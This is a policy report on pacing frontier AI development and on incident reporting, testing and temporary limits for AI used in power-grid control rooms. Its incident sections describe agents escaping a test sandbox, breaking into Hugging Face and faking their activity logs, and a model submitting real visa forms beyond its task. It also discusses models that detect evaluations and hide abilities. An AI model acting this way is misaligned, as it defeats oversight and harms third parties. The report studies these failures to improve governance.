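| OpenAI's published framework | Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | "High" and "Critical" | OpenAI | Deployment at High; unprotected development at Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Whether a model advances the frontier | Any model that does | Anthropic | Use of the model to improve future models | 14 days |
| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not yet set | Not yet set | Development beyond the limit | A milestone in monitoring AI |

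Perplexity has one advantage over most tests. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), models outgrow benchmarks, as happened with the longest hacking tasks at Britain's AI Security Institute, but pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems, and loss does not measure the resulting improvement. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. A limit on pretraining would therefore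 push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

The scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.70. If the other divides it into 1,250, its average is 0.56, and it appears far past the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this. All the models would also need to be tested on the same text, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own code.

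Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble such a shared text, but they worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z would be almost as useful as one that does, but it would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, and they could also read the training code and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Subtler versions might still be hard to tell from legitimate design choices.

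Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. If someone then relaxed or broke the limit, capabilities could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would provide more time and developers could amend it. They would also add limits on research into training methods.

For infrastructure, perplexity seems more useful as a trigger for testing than as a limit, because a lower score does not show whether a model can break into a control network. A sharp fall could prompt an immediate round of hacking tests, and the developer's permission to release the model could depend on the results.

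### How far below the danger level to set the trigger

Safeguards take time to build, so a threshold set at the danger level comes too late. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and evaluating the model and building safeguards takes *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) in that time. The threshold must be below the danger level by the same factor for the safeguards to be ready when the model becomes dangerous.

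With illustrative values of 3 months for *d* and 4 months for *T*, the factor is 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, which puts the trigger at 40% of the danger level. If experts considered a model dangerous once it could reliably complete 40-hour hacking tasks, the trigger would be 16 hours, as in the invented rule above. In the table, *T* stays at 4 months and the doubling time varies.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Trigger, as a share of the danger level |
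|---|---|---|
| 7 months (software tasks, as cited by IFP) | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 4.7 months (hacking tasks, as AISI estimated in February 2026) | 1.8 times | 55% |
| 3 months (illustrative) | 2.5 times | 40% |
| 1.5 months (illustrative) | 6.3 times | 16% |

The time between tests also adds to *T*. If evaluators test every two months, a model may cross the trigger the day after a test, and they won't notice until the next one. *T* is then effectively 6 months, and with a 3-month doubling time the trigger falls to 25%.

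The doubling time can also change without warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss does not double, so its safety margin is the rate of decline multiplied by *T*. A margin that gave four months' notice at the old rate would now give about 17 days. Any fixed trigger therefore needs regular revision, preferably by someone other than the developer.

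The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in jumps. If a developer follows a model at 39% of the danger level with one four times as capable, the new model is at 156% and the trigger has given no warning. Developers can reduce this problem by testing during training. They can also use loss to forecast a model's strength, an approach Kaplan endorses.

The margin also does not have to cover the whole of *T* if crossing the trigger really halts work. With the illustrative numbers, a trigger at 80% would leave the developer about one month to keep improving the model and then require a halt of about three months. A lower trigger makes a halt less likely but subjects more harmless models to expensive evaluation. A halt at one company does not stop its competitors, so infrastructure operators still need the early warning.

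Some operators need more warning than any useful trigger can provide. Suppose a water company takes two years to replace its vulnerable equipment. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in that time, so the trigger would have to be set at about 3% of the danger level. Almost every model would exceed it. Such a company needs faster upgrades or a delay in the release of dangerous models more than an earlier trigger.

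### Changes agreed in advance

An operator faces smaller changes far more often, and a full review of each would be unworkable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a method for handling such changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Manufacturers often want to improve a device's software after it goes on sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA.

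A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a medical device obtain approval for specific future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, separately and in combination. Each protocol covers the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The maker can later introduce a change without further approval if it fits the plan and passes its tests. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, goes through the usual review.

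The maker has to commit to a pass mark before it knows the result. This makes it harder to lower the mark when a promising update falls just short.

The precedent is limited because most of the authorised devices are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess. Rost reports that none use generative AI. A retrained X-ray classifier does the same job somewhat better or worse, whereas a new version of a language model may behave differently in ways that nobody thought to list. The FDA can also recall a device if a plan turns out to allow too much.

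### An update to the control-room assistant

The transmission company could write a similar plan before it starts using the assistant, and have an outside body approve the plan. The entries below are invented.

| Change | Treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff correct a layout note | Agreed in advance | A second engineer checks it against live measurements |
| Vendor fixes a security flaw without changing the model | Agreed in advance | Install at once; repeat a short set of tests within a day |
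| Vendor moves to a newer version of the same model | Agreed in advance | Pass the replay tests, then a new silent period |
| Vendor switches to another developer's model | Outside review | Repeat all the original tests |
| Assistant gains access to a new source of data | Outside review | New hazard analysis, then tests of the affected functions |
| Assistant receives permission to operate breakers | Outside review | New hazard analysis and a separate decision on whether to allow it at all |

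Suppose the vendor announces on 1 March that a newer version of the model will take over on 1 April. The company first confirms that the assistant's purpose, permissions and data sources will stay the same. It then tests both versions by replaying 300 past incidents that it has never shown to the vendor. The old version gives useful advice in 240 of them and the new one in 255. But in one incident the new version recommends opening a line while a parallel line is out for repair, a mistake the old version did not make. The plan allows no unsafe recommendations, so the update fails even though the new version gave useful advice more often.

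The company now wants to keep the old version but may not be able to. A device maker usually controls its own software, but this vendor depends on a developer that might shut down the old model on 1 April. The company would then have to choose between an update that failed its tests and no assistant. Its contract should therefore require notice of updates and also guarantee access to the old version for a fixed period after any replacement, say 90 days.

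Small updates can also add up. If the plan lets each update reduce the share of useful advice by one percentage point, ten updates could reduce it by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the version the outside body originally approved closes this loophole.

### Gaming, unnoticed gains and delay

Even a well-designed checkpoint depends on tests that the model may recognise. Rost writes that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Evaluators can respond by disguising tests and examining how the model behaves in ordinary use. They should also trust low scores less than high ones, because a model can hide an ability but can hardly fake a successful attack.

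An AI system can become more capable without a new model. The AI Security Institute found that models did better in its evaluations when they could use more tokens, and better software around a model can have a similar effect. A checkpoint that applies only at release would miss these gains. Stelling and colleagues recommend checking safeguards throughout a model's life because new tools and new methods of attack can defeat them even if the model stays the same. Developers can repeat evaluations on a fixed schedule and after any major change to the surrounding software. For operators, a new data source or a wider permission should be enough on its own to trigger a new check.

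Checkpoints also delay useful systems, and cautious companies carry more of the burden. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped a closed training environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost". A common rule would spread the burden across competitors. IFP would limit it by restricting only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or wider use of existing models, so these resources would not sit idle.

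If the transmission company's current system works well, delaying an update by a month does little harm. But if the update corrects a tendency to give bad switching advice, the delay leaves engineers relying on a system the company knows is faulty. The plan should let the company switch off the affected function while it tests the correction.

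## Reporting and investigating incidents

Some faults will get past every test and checkpoint, and the people who could correct them often learn of them only through incident reports. Somebody has to notice the event, decide that it counts as an incident and tell the right body before a deadline. An investigator then has to find the cause, the responsible company has to fix it, and other users of the product need to hear about it.

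The word "incident" has no agreed meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025, and uses the word for both events that caused harm and near misses. Most laws use narrower definitions, which left out some serious events in 2026.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public products from attacking other systems. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for less of it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The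 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on an internal software server, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through that server, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
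| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find signs that an intruder had administrator access |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations |
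| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US State Department. The model's task was to complete a practice copy of a form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

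In the third case, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI, mentions this case alongside the Hugging Face breach. The public heard of such incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Kara concludes that the existing reporting rules have important gaps.

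### Detection

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem about eight weeks before the company understood it. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May did not get this information to the leaders who handled the July outage. The staff who answered the June alert had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its monitoring tools had worked at least partly, but the findings did not reach anyone who both knew the whole situation and had the authority to stop the test.

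Victims sometimes notice an incident before the developer does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised the delay. A system that accepts reports only from developers would have received no report of this case for two months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with an easy way for the public to report incidents.

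Bad advice in a control room is hard to detect because it looks like good advice. The hypothetical transmission company's best way to detect it is the separate calculation from live measurements. Each time this calculation blocks a recommendation, the software can save the recommendation, its sources and the measurements. The company then has a record of its near misses even if the engineer on duty is too busy to write anything down.

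### Deciding what counts

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, federal guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, distinguishes incidents by whether the AI system is the source or the target. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches the rules or safeguards meant to keep it to its task and under human oversight. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or information. The Hugging Face breach was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

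Hoefer explains that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. But it does not qualify if an attacker directs the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a document. This distinction helps investigators because the remedies differ, but whoever files the first report may not yet know whether there was an attacker.

California's SB 53 ties incident reporting mainly to harm. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report critical safety incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local reports that they must also disclose dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. A harm threshold is easy to apply after an accident, but it excludes most of the events that could have warned of the accident.

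*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more flexible definition of an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to threats to national security. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit a software flaw. If a single customer without that expertise did so with the model's help, the event would be reportable, even if the flaw was harmless.

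This definition covers near misses automatically, and the transmission company could use it too. If the company claims in its safety argument that the assistant never shows a switching recommendation based on an outdated layout, every such recommendation becomes reportable. But a developer with a vague argument has little to report, because hardly any event can contradict it, so an independent reviewer would have to examine the argument first. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly deployed models and the most extreme threats, so it would miss most failures inside a utility.

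Laws can also miss incidents that involve models they don't cover. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a summary of a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that such thresholds cannot account for AI agents. It proposes judging risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where it runs, so a small model that can operate circuit breakers would be considered riskier than a large one that drafts letters.

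### Deadlines and recipients

Operators and developers have different reporting duties, and several of these are not yet in force.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, the US infrastructure cyber-incident law | A qualifying cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
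| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | National market surveillance authority | No practical effect on the listed infrastructure uses until 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty has applied since August 2025 |
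| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deceptive model behaviour | 15 days after discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | New state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| CIP-008-6, a NERC grid security standard | A cyber incident that compromises, or attempts to compromise, covered systems | 1 hour; end of the next day for attempts | Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center and CISA | In force |
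| Form OE-417 | Grid disturbances and cyber events above set thresholds, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes | 1 hour for the most serious events, longer for others | US Department of Energy | In force |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. CISA proposed a rule to implement it in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish the rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026. Until the rule takes effect, CIRCIA itself does not require any operator to report, although utilities must already send CISA some reports under CIP-008-6. The final text is not public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*,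 so nobody outside government knows which companies and incidents it will cover.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's high-risk rules, including the incident-reporting rule for infrastructure. A utility's vendor has no duty to report under that rule for another year, though the developer of the underlying model may already have a separate duty.

A reporting deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 20 July, when it found that its agents were involved in the breach, the report would have been due on 4 August. If the 15 days had started on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, it would have been due on 10 June, a month before they attacked Hugging Face. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look hard for incidents. Lawmakers could counter this by starting the clock when the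 company should reasonably have known about the event, or by requiring the monitoring that would have revealed it.

Very short deadlines also limit what a report can contain. An hour after a blackout, staff are still restoring power and can report little beyond the size of the outage. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report works better here than one long form. For AI incidents, the first notice should include the product and model version, because other utilities can act on those before anyone has found the cause.

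### Which rules covered the Hugging Face breach

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the models had escaped during an evaluation. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is sensible for stolen laptops and phishing emails, but hard to defend when a developer's agents break into another company.

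Under the text of SB 53 published by the law firm Sidley, large developers submit to the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover what might happen, so the state would not learn from them that a model had just broken out.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI, but that alone does not prove that the AI Act required it to. GovAI objects that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

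Neither New York's law nor CIRCIA was in effect yet. Even if CIRCIA had been in force, the reporting duty would have fallen on organisations that suffer a cyber incident, and the final text would determine whether an AI company is covered. The electricity rules did not apply. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not yet know who was responsible.

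The public therefore learned of the breach mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED points out that other developers may have had such incidents without disclosing them. OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### The federal process since October

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The force's 120-day period ends on 12 February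 2027.

The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for reporting late. A developer that depends on the government for contracts or goodwill may still report promptly, while one with less to lose can delay.

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA appeared the next day and are openly voluntary. The ten practices fall into five stages.

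| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

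The recovery practice addresses a mistake in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but note that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. A utility that gave its assistant control of breakers could use the same five stages.

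Notifying every affected party takes longer than notifying one victim. In later updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it would continue to notify their owners directly. An electricity incident can also affect a neighbouring network whose managers have never heard of the AI product involved.

### Investigation, correction and shared lessons

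OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from their report, including that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, both of which a regulator would ask about.

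CSET proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Ortega proposes giving a government agency extensive black-box access to the model, some white-box access, and relevant documents. Developers would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and it could coordinate an emergency response. It could then require all relevant developers, not only the one that reported, to improve their safeguards. The power over other developers is the most useful part for infrastructure, because several products may have the same weakness. Ortega models the proposal on existing American rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms.

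Investigators will not always find the cause through access alone. Some agents in the Hugging Face case faked parts of their own activity logs, and Matias and Zhang argue more generally that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They believe there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this problem. Investigators therefore need records that the AI system cannot change, such as a control room's breaker log.

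GovAI's seven recommendations cover the whole process. The table pairs each one with a relevant fact from the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A team saw agents on the internet in May, and no rule required OpenAI to tell anyone |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The agents escaped during an internal evaluation |
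| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose to admit investigators and agreed the limits with them |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Agents faked some of their logs |
| Test legal protection for candid, early reports | California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure |
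| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but no regulator has a specific duty to check it |

Most of these would also help with failures inside a service, but the brief concerns frontier developers, so an electricity regulator would have to write its own version for operators and vendors. Common formats for incident reports would also help. Matias and Zhang warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents. If one utility records "bad AI output" and another records "switching error" for the same fault, nobody will connect the two reports.

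### Near misses, aviation and overload

The strongest practical argument for reporting near misses is that they far outnumber accidents. In the invented simulator figures, the assistant gives unsafe advice in 1 of 100 incidents, and staff miss 1 in 20 of those errors. If 20 utilities use the same product and each has 100 relevant incidents a year, together they will receive unsafe advice about 20 times a year, and staff will catch 19 of the errors. A rule that covers only accidents would produce one report a year, while a rule that also covers near misses would produce 20, enough to notice that most involve an outdated layout note.

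A single utility would see about one such event a year and could easily dismiss it as bad luck. Pooling reports is therefore essential, and aviation has long done this. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots and others send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could penalise them. According to TinyFish, NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form that names the reporter, keeping no copy. The FAA waives fines for unintentional violations reported within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

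AI developers could not simply copy this system. There are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess which company a report came from even without its name. There are enough utilities for anonymity to work, at least for common products. Aviation also relies on individuals, who can report mistakes that their employers would prefer not to disclose, and control-room engineers should have the same option. TinyFish compares the aviation system with SAFE, an alliance that has proposed its own arrangements for sharing AI incidents. Reports would go to the alliance itself, and companies that disclose incidents would have no formal legal protection.

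Too many reports can bury the important ones. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, so a rule that counted each unauthorised action separately would be useless. The federal definition of a control near miss could also cover a great deal, because, as Hoefer describes it, it includes events that created a "reasonably foreseeable" or imminent risk of a control incident.

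The electricity sector has so far had the opposite problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* cites NERC's count of only 16 reports in the first four years of CIP-008-6, none of which met the standard's own definition of a reportable incident. Attacks may seldom succeed, utilities may fail to detect them, or the reporting threshold may be too high, but 16 reports are too few to tell which.

Grouping reports by cause would keep the volume manageable. A utility could immediately report any near miss that got past two safeguards, and send a quarterly count of those that the first safeguard stopped. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers a similar division, with mandatory reports above a threshold and voluntary reports below it. Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure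 that makes reports easier to file. Software that fills in most of the form from saved logs would make filing easier for the transmission company.

### Legal protection and accountability

A candid report may state what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguard was missing. Hoefer points out that such a report is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company's lawyers will therefore want it short and vague, but a short, vague report is much less useful to other companies.

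*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would pair this with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests approved auditors could help detect. The combination is important because a company given only protection could report a small problem and stay silent about a large one.

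Confidentiality is a weaker form of protection, and California already provides it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). CalMatters (2025) reports that state legislators and the governor can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries starting in 2027. The summaries may be enough for legislators, but they will come too late for a utility that uses a model involved in an incident.

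For infrastructure, the aviation compromise seems about right. A company that promptly reports a near miss should not face a fine for it or see the report used against it in court. If customers or workers are harmed, they should be able to seek compensation, and investigators should be able to publish what happened. The protection should cover only the report itself. Breaker logs, emails and contracts would remain available as evidence, so a company could not hide an accident by reporting it.

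### One recipient or several

One cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Energy representatives on a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) panel in July 2026 listed eight federal regulations they considered duplicative or conflicting, according to a summary by Ampyx Cyber. The panel had only six members, two of them from energy, and neither came from a company that only transmits electricity. But electric, gas, oil and water groups had made the same complaint to CISA a month earlier. A separate GAO review counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies.

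Duplicate reports take time from the people trying to fix the problem, but several agencies may need the information. The Department of Energy understands the grid and CISA can warn other sectors, but neither necessarily has staff who can examine a language model. People may also report less candidly to a regulator than to an agency that cannot punish them, which is why NASA rather than the FAA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

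A single form that goes to several agencies would preserve most of the benefits. Electric utilities already have a small version of this, since they may submit their CIP-008-6 reports on Form OE-417. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least as strict or substantially similar.

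A shared form would need to include questions about AI. CISA's new form, released on 9 November, includes a question on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. None of these categories covers an AI assistant that recommends opening the wrong line.

### Who reports the control-room incident

Suppose the overload at the transmission company cuts off 400 megawatts of demand for 40 minutes. The company would have to send Form OE-417 to the Department of Energy within an hour. Since an engineer opened the line, the company could truthfully report a switching error without mentioning the assistant.

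The other rules would probably not fill this gap. If an outdated note caused the bad advice, there was no attacker, so CIRCIA and CIP-008-6 would not apply. Nor was this a control incident, because the assistant did what the engineer asked. The EU's infrastructure trigger would not cover an outage that staff repair within the hour, because such an outage is not "irreversible". The incident that most concerns a utility can therefore go unreported as an AI incident under all of these rules.

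If somebody does investigate, no single company has all the evidence.

| Company | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|
| Transmission company | Breaker log, live measurements, layout notes and the engineer's account |
| Vendor | Product version, instructions to the model and any record of the passages it retrieved |
| Developer | Changes in the latest model, and complaints from other customers |

Hugging Face and OpenAI were in a similar position until 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation and had seen the name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. They connected their findings within days because the agents had left distinctive traces and both companies were willing to talk. By contrast, a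 bad recommendation leaves no stolen password to match, and companies that may end up suing each other are less likely to share their files.

The investigators could separate the two main explanations by replaying the evening's alarms with the old and new versions of the model, giving each version the outdated note in some runs and the corrected note in others. They would run each of the four combinations perhaps 50 times, because the model's answers vary. If both models give the unsafe advice only with the outdated note, the transmission company has to fix how it updates its documents. If only the new model gives it, and does so with either note, the developer's update is at fault, and every other utility using that version needs a warning immediately. If the advice appears only when the new model reads the outdated note, both contributed. The old model may have detected a conflict between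 the note and the alarms that the new one missed.

This test needs the transmission company's documents, the vendor's software and both versions of the developer's model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among areas for future work, so operators cannot yet rely on a federal standard to bring these materials together. The transmission company can already use its contract to require that whichever company first suspects the assistant tell the other two within a day, that all three use one incident number in their reports, and that each preserve its evidence for a year. Similarly, Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain because the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to see how others use it.

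The contract should also give outside investigators access to all three sets of evidence and to the old model. If the developer has deleted the old model, the investigators cannot run two of the four replays and may be unable to tell whether the update put other utilities at risk.

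## Temporary limits on use

Finding the cause of an incident can take weeks, and other utilities keep using the same product in the meantime. A temporary limit on use can protect them until investigators know more. Whoever orders one has to act on incomplete evidence and consider what the service will run on instead.

### What a limit restricts and the choices that define it

The broadest limit withdraws a whole model, which stops every product built on it. A narrower one disables a single function, so the hypothetical transmission company might lose the assistant's switching recommendations but keep its alarm grouping. An authority can also have a network connection cut, which blocks an attacker who is using it but also disables any product that runs on the vendor's servers. For an AI agent, the authority can require human approval for each action, so that the agent can propose opening a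 breaker but cannot open it on its own.

Different companies control different ways of limiting an AI system's use. Only the developer can withdraw a model from all its customers, while the vendor usually controls individual functions and the operator controls connections and permissions. An authority with power only over developers may therefore have to interrupt many services to stop one bad function in a control room.

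Seven choices define a limit. The order in the last column is invented.

| Choice | What the authority must settle | Order for the control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or finding permits an order | An unsafe recommendation leads to a switching action at any utility with the product |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the authority must be | Records make it plausible that the product contributed |
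| Decision-maker | Who signs the order | The electricity regulator, after consulting the utilities affected |
| Duration | When the order expires | After 10 days |
| Renewal | What an extension requires | New written findings, for at most two further periods of 10 days |
| Appeal | Who can contest the order, and whether it stays in force meanwhile | The vendor or any affected utility, in court; the order stays in force |
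| Test for lifting | What evidence ends the order early | The cause is known, and the corrected product passes the replay tests |

Weak evidence is enough to limit an AI system's use for the first ten days, because a mistaken limit does little harm in that time. Renewing a mistaken limit adds to the harm, so the regulator should need stronger evidence for each renewal.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

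The most important case so far began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was testing access about once a minute, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

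| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives; Anthropic disables both models that evening |
| 14 June | More than 100 technology and security executives ask the government to lift the order |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
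| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

#### The legal power

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

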